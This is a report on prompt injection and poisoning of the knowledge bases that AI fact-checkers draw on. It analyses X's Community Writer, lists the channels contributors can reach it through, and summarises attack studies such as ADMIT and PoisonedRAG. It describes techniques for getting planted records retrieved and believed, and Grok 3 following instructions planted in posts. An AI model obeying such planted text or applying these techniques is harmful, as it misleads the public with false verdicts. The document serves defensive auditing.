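# Prompt injection through user-contributed knowledge bases in AI fact-checking

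## How an AI fact-checker uses records that other people wrote

An AI fact-checker is a program that searches for evidence about a claim and uses a language model to judge the claim against that evidence. The verdict is usually "supported," "refuted" or "not enough information." Some fact-checkers search the open web, while others search a knowledge base, which is a stored collection of records such as wiki passages, crowd-written notes, submitted corrections and past fact-checks. In some systems, people outside the operator's staff can write some of these records. A contributor can then plant a record that changes a later verdict, either by giving the model an instruction or by stating a falsehood as evidence. Security researchers mostly discuss this problem as a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker gets text into a language model's input to make the model depart from its operator's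 instructions.

The basic design is older than current language models. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) traces its standard form to FEVER, a 2018 research competition in which one component retrieved evidence and another judged the claim against it. FEVER used claims that Wikipedia could settle, so publicly edited text has served as evidence from early on. *ADMIT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study of attacks on fact-checkers, lists Wikipedia both among the trusted sources that these systems draw on and among the publicly editable sources that an attacker can poison.

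### From claim to verdict

The system first works out what to check. A single sentence from a speech or social-media post often contains several assertions. In the pipeline from *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026), the model breaks a complex claim into sub-claims before it searches.

Some pipelines then look up whether a fact-checker has already dealt with the claim. In CheckThat!, a series of research competitions on automated fact-checking, this lookup comes directly after the selection of claims worth checking and before any new search for evidence (*DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026*, 2026). It saves work because misleading claims tend to recur. Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, calls earlier fact-checks a highly effective source of evidence, but notes that researchers regard using them as cheating, since nobody has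 checked a claim on the day it first appears. The lookup also makes old verdicts inputs to new ones, so anyone who can edit the archive can affect both.

The next step is to write the queries. *ClaimCheck* (2025) describes a system that turns the claim into web searches, summarises the articles it finds, combines the summaries, and searches again if the combined evidence leaves gaps. *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025) describes the baseline system from a competition on real-world claims. That system expands the query before searching, which gives the search more wording to match. A system that searches a stored archive instead of the web can do the same things.

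Retrieval is the search step that picks the records most relevant to the claim. In the formulation by Usmanova and colleagues, the system selects the *k* most relevant documents from a collection, then predicts a label from the claim and those documents. The selected documents are usually called the top-k, and *k* is often small. Records ranked below the top-k have no influence on the verdict, however good they are. In *Stick to What You Know* (2026), a study of how to train language models, the fact-checker queries Wikimedia's search service for the five most relevant Wikipedia pages, cuts them into chunks, ranks the chunks again and keeps five. The fact-checker in *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC* (2024) starts from roughly a thousand web documents per claim, scraped in advance, and passes ten chunks to the model.

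The language model then reads the claim and the selected records and returns a verdict with a written justification. A fluent justification is weak evidence that the verdict is sound. For instance, the system in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* gives the model a human fact-checker's verdict and has it write an article supporting that verdict. If someone altered the verdict before the model received it, the model would presumably write an equally confident article supporting the wrong verdict.

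When Usmanova and colleagues tested nine models on four datasets, the verdicts depended heavily on what retrieval returned. Accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points when they replaced the retrieved evidence with evidence that human annotators had marked as relevant. On ClimateCheck, a dataset that pairs social-media posts about climate with scientific abstracts, the language models were less accurate with retrieved evidence than with the claim alone. The poor evidence in these tests came from ordinary search noise, without any attack.

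### How the search ranks records

Most current systems rank records with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, a vector, that a trained model computes from a piece of text, in such a way that texts on similar matters get vectors pointing in similar directions. The system computes a vector for every record in advance, computes another for the query when a claim arrives, and compares them. A common measure is cosine similarity:

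sim(*q*, *r*) = (*q* · *r*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*r*‖)

Here *q* is the query's vector and *r* is the record's. The score is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The system sorts the records by this score and keeps the top *k*. AIC CTU's 2024 fact-checker works this way. Its designers say that embedding the whole store takes less time than running a slower model over every claim-document pair, and that they can reuse the vectors.

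Older methods match words instead. The two best known, TF-IDF and BM25, score a record by the words it shares with the query and give rare words more weight. Which approach works better depends on the dataset. On SciFact, a set of biomedical claims, Usmanova and colleagues found that a later AIC CTU system recovered 73% of the relevant abstracts in its top five, against 22% for TF-IDF. On AVeriTeC's open-web evidence, TF-IDF did better, with 13% against less than 8% for either of the two competition systems. Some builders therefore combine both approaches, as the AVeriTeC 2025 baseline does.

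For security, the similarities between the two methods matter more than the differences. Both measure how closely a record's text relates to the query, not whether the record is true. A passage that confirms a claim can score almost the same as one that refutes it, because the two use much the same vocabulary. A record's author and history don't affect the ranking either, unless the operator adds some other signal.

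### Why a model can take evidence for an order

The system gives the model one long text containing the operator's instructions (judge this claim, use the evidence below, answer in this format), then the claim, then the records. The operator intends the model to follow the instructions and treat the rest as material to evaluate, but the model has no reliable way to maintain that distinction.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why prompt injection is hard to prevent by comparing it with SQL injection, a database attack nearly thirty years old. In SQL injection, someone types a database command into a field meant for ordinary data, such as a name, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command and the data apart so that the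 database engine never treats the data as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation. It predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from all the text so far, and it receives the operator's sentences and a stranger's sentences alike as tokens. In his example, a recruiter uses a system to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the system to approve it. The line can work as an instruction even though it arrived as data.

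*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) presents a proof that prompt injection cannot be perfectly prevented in models that map instructions and data into the same vector space without some enforced separation. The proof does not show how often attacks will succeed against a particular system. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that delimiters, role labels and written warnings are useful but do not strictly separate instructions from data. This may be partly because models judge who is speaking more by how a text sounds than by its label, as Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) report in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*.

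Prompt injection comes in two forms, which differ in who supplies the hostile text. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, calls prompt injection direct when the system's own user types in the hostile instructions. In indirect prompt injection, a third party controls something the system will read, such as a web page or a stored document, and the user is often the victim. For a fact-checker, the direct attacker is the person who submits the claim. The indirect attacker wrote a record, perhaps months earlier, and does not need to use the fact-checker. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, point out that indirect injection can reach more people, because one hostile document can affect every user whose query retrieves it.

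### Instructions and falsehoods

An attacker who can write to the knowledge base does not have to give the model orders. Schlichtkrull makes this point with a website that sells airline tickets to AI agents. The site could carry a line ordering the agent to ignore cheaper competitors. It could also promise a large refund after purchase, which it has no intention of paying. The refund promise contains no instruction, and an agent looking for the cheapest ticket would act on it for perfectly good reasons. He calls this an attack by content, and sets it in a two-by-two division of attacks:

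| | Direct: the user supplies the hostile text | Indirect: the system finds the hostile text in a document |
|---|---|---|
| **Instruction** | Classic prompt injection: the user orders the model to drop its rules | Indirect prompt injection: the document contains an order to the model |
| **Data** | Persuasive adversarial prompt: the user talks the model round with a story or an argument | Attack by content: the document contains false, biased or misleading information |

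Schlichtkrull describes indirect data attacks as previously unstudied. That seems too strong, at least for systems that answer questions from a document store, because Wu and colleagues cite work from 2023 that planted fabricated passages to mislead such systems. His distinction is still sound, and his reason for it applies directly to fact-checkers. Defences against prompt injection mostly look for commands, but a false statement contains no command and generally can't be told from a true one by its wording.

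An instruction such as "approve this" is neither true nor false, so evidence can't refute it, and the remedy is to stop the model from obeying it. A false report of a medical trial contains no instruction, and the remedy is to check whether the trial happened. An operator who fully solves one of these problems may have done nothing about the other.

Published terminology blurs the distinction between false content and hidden instructions. NIST classes knowledge base poisoning as indirect prompt injection and gives the example of PoisonedRAG, an attack that plants passages to produce chosen answers to chosen questions. Ahmed and colleagues use the same term for documents that carry concealed instructions. Wu and colleagues call their attack "knowledge poisoning" in the title and an indirect prompt injection in the body, although their own rules forbid the attacker to write malicious instructions.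 OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes widely used lists of software risks, defines indirect prompt injection in *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* as external content that alters the model's behaviour in unintended ways. That definition is broad enough to include a plain lie. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, OWASP's 2026 list keeps prompt injection in first place and has separate entries for data and model poisoning and for weaknesses in vectors and embeddings. A team that audits against only one of these headings could easily miss either false content or hidden instructions.

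This report covers two kinds of attack. A planted instruction is text in a record that tells the model what to do. A planted falsehood is false or misleading evidence in a record that contains no instruction. The term "indirect prompt injection" on its own refers to planted instructions.

### One claim and five records

Suppose a fact-checker receives the claim that drinking hibiscus tea every day can replace blood-pressure tablets. It searches a shared archive to which newspapers, charities and registered volunteers all contribute, with *k* set to five. The whole case is invented, and retrieval returns these records:

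| Rank | Record | Contributor | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Earlier fact-check | A newspaper's fact-checking desk | A verdict of "refuted" on a nearly identical claim |
| 2 | Research note | An account opened last month | The planted text |
| 3 | Patient guidance | A heart charity | Advice not to stop tablets without seeing a doctor |
| 4 | Wiki passage on hibiscus | Volunteer editors | Small trials found a modest fall in blood pressure, and none tested the tea as a replacement |
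| 5 | Crowd-written note | A volunteer | A comment that a popular post making the claim gives no source |

With the planted record absent, the evidence points one way and the verdict should be "refuted". The attacker wants "supported".

In the instruction version, the research note begins like an ordinary summary of what people say about hibiscus tea, which is enough for it to rank well. Further down, it includes an instruction for the fact-checking model to mark the claim as supported, whatever the other records contain. The note offers no evidence. A person who read the whole note would probably notice something odd, unless the instruction was hidden from human readers.

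In the falsehood version, the note contains no text addressed to the model. It describes a clinical trial in which patients replaced their tablets with the tea and came to no harm. The number of patients and the hospital are plausible, but the trial never took place. A volunteer moderator could read every word without noticing a problem, because nothing in the text shows that the trial was invented.

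A record can also do both, and some records are hard to classify. If the note claimed that the newspaper had withdrawn its earlier fact-check, it would contain no order, but it would be meant only to make the model discount another record. Under the definitions above it is a planted falsehood, because someone can check the claim by asking the newspaper.

In every version, the planted record replaces one honest record in the top five. None of the other four supports the claim. The newspaper's fact-check refutes it, and the charity's guidance warns against acting on it. Wu and colleagues use the same proportions, one hostile passage among five, to illustrate the conditions they assume, because a real fact-checker will normally have found some good evidence as well. For the attack to succeed, the planted record therefore has to outweigh the honest evidence beside it.

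## Listing every way a contributor can reach the fact-checker

The attacker in the hibiscus example used the most obvious route, the body of a record. A record in a shared archive usually also has a title, a link, an author's name and a date, and outsiders may control all of them. Other people may be able to rate the record or ask the archive to correct it. An operator who hasn't listed these channels will probably protect the body text and leave some of the others open.

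### How to make the list

The inventory should cover every store that the fact-checker searches, including stores that belong to someone else. For each store, the operator answers four questions:

1. Who can add or change text there?
2. Which fields do they control?
3. Does anyone approve the text before the fact-checker can retrieve it?
4. Where does the text enter a model's prompt?

Often, more people can write to a knowledge base than have accounts on it. For example, an archive that only staff can edit directly may import a partner organisation's records every night, which lets the partner's contributors add text to it too.

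Each field needs its own entry, because software often treats fields differently. For instance, a system might strip hidden text from the body of a note but paste the title into the prompt unchanged.

Under approval, the operator should note which version the moderator saw. If contributors can edit a record after a moderator approves it, the approved text may no longer be there.

The question about prompts applies to every model call, not just the one that produces the verdict. In ClaimCheck, for instance, a hostile article would reach the summarising step in full and later steps only in shortened form. The list should also include text that never enters a prompt but affects the search ranking, since it can determine which records reach the model.

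A list made store by store can still miss things, so it's worth also working backward from the prompts. The operator takes a logged prompt from each model call, marks every passage that staff did not write, and traces each one to its author. This tends to catch text that nobody thought of as coming from a store, such as the description of a linked page. The most urgent entries are those where anyone can write text that goes straight into a prompt without approval.

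### Channels that are easy to miss

A single social-media post can bring in text from at least three parties: the post's author, the owner of a linked website, and people who asked for a fact-check. An inventory with one entry for "the post" would miss two of them. X's *Search Eligible Posts*, a reference page for developers whose programs write fact-checking notes, lists what a program can fetch along with each post. This includes the title and description of any linked page, alternative text for images, poll options, the author's profile, and free-text suggestions and source links from those who asked for a fact-check.

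A link needs two entries, one for the address and one for the page it leads to. The page's owner can change the page after a moderator has reviewed it. If the fact-checker fetches the page while checking a claim, hostile text on it counts as live web injection.

Ratings, likes and view counts can push a record up the ranking or cause the system to drop it, although they are numbers and can't contain a planted instruction or falsehood. That influence may be enough for an attacker who has no write access to the text.

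Moderators expect a correction request to argue that a record is wrong, so a dishonest one doesn't stand out. X has built a similar channel into an AI system. In February 2026 it began testing Collaborative Notes, in which a user's request prompts an AI model to draft a note and the community then refines it "through ratings and suggestions", as Social Media Today's *X Tests Collaborative AI-Powered Community Notes* quotes the company. According to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*, the system reviews new input from contributors and decides whether a new version is a meaningful improvement. The suggestions belong in the inventory because they are contributor text that the system considers when it rewrites a note. An auditor would also want to know whether ratings of one version carry over to the next.

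The fact-checker's own past verdicts are the easiest route to overlook, because the system wrote them. A verdict may still contain material from a contributor's record, and once the system has stored the verdict, the contributor's name may no longer be attached to it.

### The Community Writer and its scale

X's Community Writer is a useful example because its developers have published its design and code. It writes for Community Notes, X's programme for adding context to misleading posts. Volunteers propose short notes with sources, and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note to everyone only when raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Since September 2025, outsiders have also been able to run AI programs that propose notes.

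*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written entirely by people who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, describes the system as it stood from 2 to 29 June 2026. In those four weeks the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of the notes that X showed as helpful. Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had notes only from AI writers.

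The developers supplied these figures, but outside counts also show rapid growth. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* attributed 7.4% of notes to all AI writers combined between September 2025 and March 2026, an average that includes the slow first months. Later in 2026, Indicator, an outlet that covers online deception, reported that eight AI accounts were writing half of X's notes.

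The Community Writer decides whether to propose a note on a post and what the note should contain, rather than returning "supported" or "refuted". An attacker might want it to write a note against an accurate post, or to write nothing about a false one. Human raters help protect against the first, since they decide which notes the public sees. They offer much less protection against the second, because they can't rate a note that the system never proposed, and another writer would have to propose one instead.

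The comments below on what a hostile contributor could do are analysis of the published design. They do not describe reported attacks.

### How users choose which posts it examines

The Community Writer takes candidate posts from four feeds that X compiles from user activity. Posts enter the three smaller feeds when users explicitly request a note. The largest feed uses implicit signals, such as a user asking X's chatbot Grok whether a post is true, and one such signal can be enough to include a post. The smallest feed carries about 430 posts a day and the largest about 24,400. X also considers how useful each requester's earlier requests were.

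*Request a Note* (Chuai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that any account with a verified phone number can request a note, and reports 5.9 million requests from 1.7 million users between July 2024 and May 2025. A little over half of the English-language posts with at least five requests received a note, but the paper estimates that requests prompted only about 12% of those notes. All the writers in that period were human and could choose any post. The Community Writer picks from the feeds, so requests influence its choices much more.

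Before drafting a note, the system runs a model that predicts whether a post will get a helpful note. The model's inputs include likes, replies, reposts, views, and details of the author's account. In June it let through 17% of posts from the largest feed. The developers switch it off for the smallest feed, where demand is highest. A later filter, which judges whether a draft is likely to succeed, is also more permissive when more users have asked for a note.

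This sensibly directs effort where users want it. But a coordinated group could use requests to draw attention to an accurate post and, by moving it into a smaller feed, lower the standard that a draft has to meet. The group could also try to crowd out other work, because each queue serves the newest posts first. However, the requests alone would not make a note false, and the writing models can decline to write a note.

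### What the writing models read

Two models write the notes. One is Grok 4.20, which SpaceXAI's developers run with a long prompt. The other, CN Grok, is a version of Grok with extra training on Community Notes data, and it runs with a shorter prompt.

That shorter prompt contains the post, brief guidance, and a list of the top sources that users suggested in their requests, which are links to posts on X. The list probably gives a hostile contributor more direct influence over the evidence than any other channel in this system. The same people can ask the system to examine a post and suggest what it should read about it. If enough of them suggested one link, it could presumably reach the top of the list, since X's interface supplies a count for each link. The linked post could contain a planted falsehood or instruction, but the attack would work only if CN Grok opened the post and gave it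 weight.

Timing may help such a group. If the system first processes a post within 45 minutes of publication, it can try again 45 minutes later. Miller and colleagues note that users may leave suggestions in the meantime.

Users can also attach free text to a request, and X makes that text available to AI writers. The published description of CN Grok's prompt mentions the links but not the free text. The full prompts are public, so an auditor can check whether they include the free text.

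Both writing models can search X and the web. On X they can fetch posts, profiles, images and video, so the platform is in effect a knowledge base that any account can add to without approval. A hostile contributor could publish a post about a claim and wait for a search to find it. The filter that judges whether a draft is likely to succeed has the same search tools, so the same planted post could mislead both a writing model and the filter.

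Searching X is not unusual for an AI note writer. Mahadevan's *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check* describes one that uses published fact-checks, government data, newsroom reporting, and other posts on X that the current post may misrepresent.

Whoever wrote the post being checked can also reach the fact-checker, because the post's wording can shape the search. In *World's First AI Community Note*, Young planned to have his note writer search on keywords instead of the whole post, because he found that whole posts were often biased or confusing for language models. For posts with images or video, one of the Community Writer's filters takes in a screenshot of the post and full-page screenshots of every source the draft cites. A defence that scans only text would miss words inside an image.

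### How ratings and past notes come back in

One filter compares each new draft with the Community Writer's own latest notes, up to 100 that raters found helpful and up to 100 that raters found unhelpful or that the system deleted in response to ratings. It rejects a draft that repeats a specific pattern from the second group. Outsiders can't write these notes, but their ratings decide which group a note falls into.

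A separate model deletes notes that seem unlikely to succeed. It checks for new ratings every minute and can act on as few as three when it is highly confident. If a group of approved raters voted down every accurate note on one subject, the system might delete some of those notes early and then use them as examples of what to avoid. Its filter might then reject similar drafts before raters saw them.

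Two features of the design would make this harder. First, the deletion model sorts ratings by the viewpoint that each rater's history suggests, so hostile votes from one viewpoint may count for less than votes from several. Second, the examples are replaced quickly. The Community Writer's notes were rated helpful on about 3,600 posts in the four weeks, so the latest 100 would cover less than a day. If failures accumulate at a similar pace, the group would have to keep voting to keep its examples in the prompt.

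Ratings affect the fact-checker more slowly, through training. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, 2025), written with members of the Community Notes team, treats rater feedback as a training signal for AI writers, and CN Grok was trained on data that included what people had found helpful. One person has little influence on this training because there are so many ratings, about 150 million by May 2025 according to Chuai and colleagues. A large and persistent group might have more.

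### Evidence from adversarial tests

Miller and colleagues report no adversarial test of the Community Writer. They measured how often raters found its notes helpful, how quickly it wrote them and how many ratings it used, none of which shows how it would respond to a planted post. A brief web search found no test by outsiders either, which is weak evidence that nobody has run one.

The closest public evidence comes from the Grok 3 chatbot, which searched X for relevant posts when it answered questions. In an informal demonstration by Fabian Stelzer in February 2025, a user planted instructions in posts on X, and Grok 3 followed them when a later question led it to those posts. Willison (2025), in *Grok 3 is highly vulnerable to indirect prompt injection*, described X as one of the most hostile settings he could imagine for this kind of attack. The demonstration shows that instructions in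 a stranger's post have affected a Grok model's answer at least once, but it used an older model in a different product. It also relied on distinctive keywords, which made the planted posts easy to retrieve, whereas a post about a widely discussed claim would compete with many others.

### Wikipedia, Cofacts and shared databases

The same four questions have different answers for other stores. On Wikipedia, anyone can edit most articles and the change usually appears at once, so any review comes afterwards. A fact-checker that queries the live site could read a false edit before a volunteer removes it. One that searches a downloaded copy avoids later edits, but keeps any falsehood already in it until the operator downloads a new copy. Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister project, stores facts mostly as short structured statements, which leave less room for a planted instruction than an article does,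 though a date or number can be false just as easily. Wikidata's labels and descriptions are free text, so they need their own entries in the list.

Cofacts, a volunteer project in Taiwan, accepts two kinds of contributions. People forward suspicious messages to its chatbot on the messaging app LINE and can add new ones to its database, and volunteers write replies that assess them. A system that reused this archive would compare incoming claims with the forwarded messages and then read the replies. A hostile contributor could submit a message worded to match a claim they expect to spread, then write the reply to it. An inventory that listed only the replies would omit the submitted messages, which the contributor uses to get the reply read.

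Fewer people can write to shared databases of published fact-checks. Many fact-checking organisations label their articles with ClaimReview, a standard format with fields for the claim, the verdict and the organisation's name. Services such as Google's Fact Check Explorer collect the labelled articles. Outsiders normally can't add a record unless they break into a publisher's website or persuade the service to accept a new publisher. But a false record could do more damage here, because the model would treat it as a professional verdict. The verdict field can also hold free text, so operators can't assume it contains only a word such as "false".

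The table below lists the ways a contributor can reach the Community Writer, then covers the other stores. The entries for those stores assume that the fact-checker puts the records it retrieves into the model's prompt. Operators should check the entries on write access against each service's current rules.

| Channel | Who can write | What they control | Approval before the system uses it | Where it enters | What a hostile contributor could influence (analysis, not reported attacks) |
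|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community Writer: requests for a note | Accounts with a verified phone number | Which post to request, and how many people request it | None, though X weighs requesters' past results | Feeds, queues and filter thresholds | Which posts the system examines and how strict its filters are |
| Community Writer: suggested sources | People who request a note | Links to posts on X | None apparent; the system lists the top suggestions | CN Grok's prompt | Which evidence the model reads first |
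| Community Writer: free text in requests | People who request a note | The wording | Unclear | Available to AI writers; check the public prompts | Possibly the model's reading of the post |
| Community Writer: the post itself | The post's author, and the owner of any linked page | Text, images, video, link titles | None | Writing prompts and filters | The search, the draft and the screenshot check |
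| Community Writer: other posts and profiles on X | Any account | Text, images, video | None | Search results for both writing models and one filter | The evidence for a note, and the check on that note |
| Community Writer: web pages | Website owners | The whole page | None | Search results and screenshots | The evidence, through live web injection |
| Community Writer: engagement counts | Any account | Likes, replies, reposts, views | None | The model that selects posts | Whether the system drafts a note at all |
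| Community Writer: ratings | Approved Community Notes contributors | Ratings and descriptive tags | Contributors need admission; individual ratings do not | Deletion model, training data, choice of example notes | Which notes survive and which later drafts the filter rejects |
| Community Writer: its own recent notes | The system, with raters deciding the outcome | Outcomes only | None beyond the ratings | Prompt of the filter that compares drafts | Rejection of accurate drafts that resemble past failures |
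| Collaborative Notes: suggestions | Community Notes contributors | Suggested changes | The AI system decides whether to adopt them | The step that revises the note | The wording of later versions |
| Wikipedia | Almost anyone, for most articles | Article text, titles, references | Usually none | Retrieved passages | The evidence, until someone reverts the edit or the operator replaces the copy |
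| Cofacts | Chatbot users and volunteers | Forwarded messages and replies | Usually none | Matching step and retrieved replies | Which past case the system finds, and what the reply concludes |
| Shared fact-check databases | Publishers that the service accepts | Claim, verdict, link, organisation's name | Depends on the service; often applies to the publisher and not to each record | Lookup of earlier fact-checks | A false verdict that appears to come from a professional |

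## How a planted record changes a verdict

For a planted record to change a verdict, the knowledge base has to accept it, the search has to return it when someone checks the target claim, and the model has to give it more weight than the genuine records returned with it. The model then writes a justification, which affects whether anyone notices that the verdict is wrong.

The chances of passing the first three stages multiply:

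P(verdict changes) = P(accepted) × P(retrieved, if accepted) × P(verdict changes, if retrieved)

*Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) provides numbers for the last two terms. Korn planted one false passage per question among 2.68 million Wikipedia passages. The search returned the false passage for about 61.5% of questions, and when it did, a simple question-answering system gave the attacker's answer 52.1% of the time. The product of these rates, 32%, is close to the 32.8% success rate Korn measured across all questions. But Korn put the passages directly into the store, which sets the first term to 1. If moderators had rejected nine passages in ten at random, the attack would have worked on about 3% of questions.

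The other studies in this section also put planted text directly into the store. Their success rates measure how often the text works once it is there, so a whole attack could be much less likely to succeed.

### Getting into the store

At this stage the attacker needs write access and a text that passes any review by the operator. Researchers usually justify assuming both by pointing to open platforms. He, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *FACT2FICTION* that the evidence stores in AVeriTeC come from 397,491 web sources, including sites where users write the content. That makes entry plausible for a store built from the open web, but it is weaker evidence that an attacker could get a record into a moderated archive. None of these studies measured how often a moderator would approve a planted record.

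*One Shot Dominance* (2025), which presents an attack using a single planted document, gives some indirect evidence of how suspicious the text would look. It measured perplexity, or how poorly a language model predicts a text. Awkward or garbled writing scores high. An attack that combined the question with text meant to hijack the model averaged 381.1, but the paper's own planted documents averaged 33.4, so a moderator who looks only for strange writing would probably approve them.

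The number of planted records also matters, and published figures can obscure it. Wu and colleagues describe their attack as poisoning less than one millionth of the store, which is five of FEVER's 5.4 million passages. Five passages make up about one in a thousand of SciFact's 5,183, but the fact-checker reads only the top-k passages in either case. He and colleagues express their attack as a percentage of a much smaller store, which averages 823 items per claim, so their 8% setting means about 66 planted records on one claim and their 1% setting about eight. A moderator would be far more likely to notice 66 new records about the same claim than one.

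An attacker may also be able to try again after a rejection. If each submission has a 10% chance of acceptance and the decisions are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 submissions gets in. Real decisions aren't independent, because a moderator who recognises one bad submission will look harder at the next. Still, a low acceptance rate protects a knowledge base less when contributors can submit as often as they like.

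### Getting retrieved for the target claim

A planted record enters the top *k* if it scores higher than the honest record that would otherwise rank *k*th. The attacker has to write something close enough to the claim to score that high, usually without seeing the honest records or their scores.

In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (January 2026), Chang, Bao and colleagues tested how often a planted document is retrieved when its text is unrelated to the query. They sampled 100 ordinary queries from each of 11 standard document collections, two of them built for fact-checking. For each query, they planted one document that contained an instruction to give a fixed answer and nothing about the query's subject. None of the planted documents reached the top five results.

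They overcame this by adding a short string of words to the document solely to raise its similarity score. An automated search tried many strings, kept those that moved the document's vector closer to the query's, and repeated the process. The search required knowing the query and having ordinary access to an embedding model, but not seeing the genuine documents. With strings of five to ten tokens, the planted document reached the top five for nearly every query in most collections, including both fact-checking ones. The attack cost as little as $0.21 per query.

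ADMIT appears to contradict the finding that untuned text never gets retrieved. With the retriever that Wu and colleagues used by default, about 98% of their planted passages ranked in the top five results. Each passage began with search queries derived from the claim, but even without these the figure was 84%. Korn's plainly written false passages, with no tuning, reached the top ten for 61.5% of questions.

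The results probably differ because the planted texts were about different things. Chang and colleagues planted a general-purpose instruction, while Wu and colleagues and Korn planted passages about the specific claim or question the system would later receive. Such a passage tends to rank well because it shares names, topics and vocabulary with the query. The finding of zero retrieval therefore doesn't show that a system is safe from planted falsehoods, since a falsehood that is useful to an attacker is nearly always on topic. The finding is more reassuring about planted instructions, although an attacker can surround an instruction with relevant text, as in the hibiscus example.

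Knowing the claim in advance therefore matters a great deal to the attacker, because both the tuned strings and the ADMIT passages target one particular query or claim. Someone who wants to discredit whatever a fact-checker looks up next month has no such target. But many claims are predictable, because old rumours come back and candidates repeat their lines in debates. An attacker can also plant a record first and spread the matching claim afterwards. The attacker doesn't need the exact wording either. When He and colleagues gave two fact-checkers a paraphrase of the claim that the attacker had prepared for, the attack's success rate fell only from 42.4% to 39.4% on one and from 46.0% to 39.4% on the other.

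Tuned strings work better when the attacker knows the target's embedding model. In tests by Chang and colleagues, the strings transferred unevenly between models. Those tuned on a small open model put the planted document in the top five results only 10% of the time when the target used an OpenAI model, while those tuned on the OpenAI model averaged 74% on other models. Larger and newer embedding models were no safer when the attacker could tune against them directly. Readable passages about the claim depend less on the particular model. A search using BM25, the word-matching method, returned every ADMIT passage.

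In Chang and colleagues' results, the attack's success depended on how closely the honest documents matched the query. On MS MARCO, a large collection of web passages, the fifth-ranked honest document had an average similarity to the query of 0.82 when the attack failed and 0.75 when it succeeded. The size of the store made no visible difference. A store with millions of records may still have very few about a rumour that started yesterday, so a planted record on that rumour would have few close matches to outrank.

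### Outweighing the honest records

Early tests made this stage easy for the attacker. In PoisonedRAG, an attack published in 2024, each planted passage combines wording close to the question with a generated statement of the false answer. In its best-known test, as Korn reports, the researchers planted five passages per question in a system that retrieved five, and the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. Since the planted passages could fill the whole context, the test shows little about how a model handles conflicting evidence.

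*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the PoisonedRAG attack with only one planted passage per question, and the attack succeeded on 22% to 46% of questions, depending on the model and dataset. Poor retrieval can't explain most of the failures, because the search returned at least one planted passage for 88% to 100% of questions.

According to *One Shot Dominance*, a lone false document often loses because models tend to favour answers that several documents share and answers that agree with what they learned in training. The paper's attack tries to overcome both tendencies. Its document covers every part of the question, so that it looks more complete than honest documents that each cover a part, and it claims recent support from a suitable institution. With one planted document per question and five documents retrieved, the attack succeeded on 77.8% to 87.0% of questions, averaged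 over six models. Those tests used question answering, where success meant that the attacker's answer appeared in the output. A fact-checker can instead return "not enough information" when its evidence conflicts.

### The ADMIT tests

ADMIT, by Wu and colleagues (October 2025), describes an attack specifically on fact-checking systems. The attacker can't see the target system, so the method builds a substitute. It searches the web for honest passages about the claim, which stand in for the evidence the real system will probably find. A language model drafts a false passage, and another model call judges the claim using the draft and the honest passages together. If the verdict doesn't change, the first model revises the draft and the method tests it again.

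One series of drafts was meant to make a model accept that Amsterdam is not the capital of the Netherlands. A flat denial failed. The successful draft acknowledged that Amsterdam is the capital under the constitution, but based its argument on The Hague's role as the seat of government, which also appeared in the genuine evidence. So the most convincing falsehood may agree with most of the genuine evidence and distort one detail.

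The first draft changed the substitute's verdict on 41 of 100 FEVER claims. Within five attempts, a draft succeeded on 65 claims, at an average cost of about one cent each.

For the main tests, Wu and colleagues took 100 claims from each of four datasets: FEVER, SciFact, Climate-FEVER and HealthVer, which covers health. Before the attack, the fact-checker had supported half of the claims in each set and refuted the other half. The researchers planted one to five passages per claim, retrieved five or ten, and tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several open models. An attack counted as a success only if it changed "supported" to "refuted" or the reverse. A change to "not enough information" counted as a failure, so the results leave out some of the harm an attacker could do.

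The average success rate was 86%, but that figure probably reflects conditions very favourable to the attacker. There were five planted passages, and the search retrieved only five passages in total. Nearly all of the planted ones were returned, so the models would have seen little or no genuine evidence. Success was 90% on open models, 84% on commercial models and 86% on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

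The results with ten retrieved passages are more informative. When five were planted and five were honest, the attack's success rate was 80% on open models, 67% on reasoning models and 65% on commercial ones. The table shows GPT-4o's results with one and then five of the ten passages planted.

| Planted text | FEVER | HealthVer | SciFact | Climate-FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to give the attacker's verdict | 6% → 6% | 15% → 5% | 18% → 9% | 16% → 11% |
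| PoisonedRAG passages | 19% → 49% | 22% → 43% | 28% → 75% | 37% → 62% |
| CorruptRAG passages, which call other sources outdated | 16% → 31% | 24% → 31% | 50% → 51% | 49% → 58% |
| ADMIT passages | 44% → 63% | 21% → 59% | 48% → 82% | 40% → 67% |

The first number in each cell is the closest match for an attacker who gets one record into a store with plenty of good evidence. On GPT-4o, one ADMIT passage changed between 21% and 48% of verdicts. That is well below the headline figure, but still a serious failure rate for a system meant to catch false claims.

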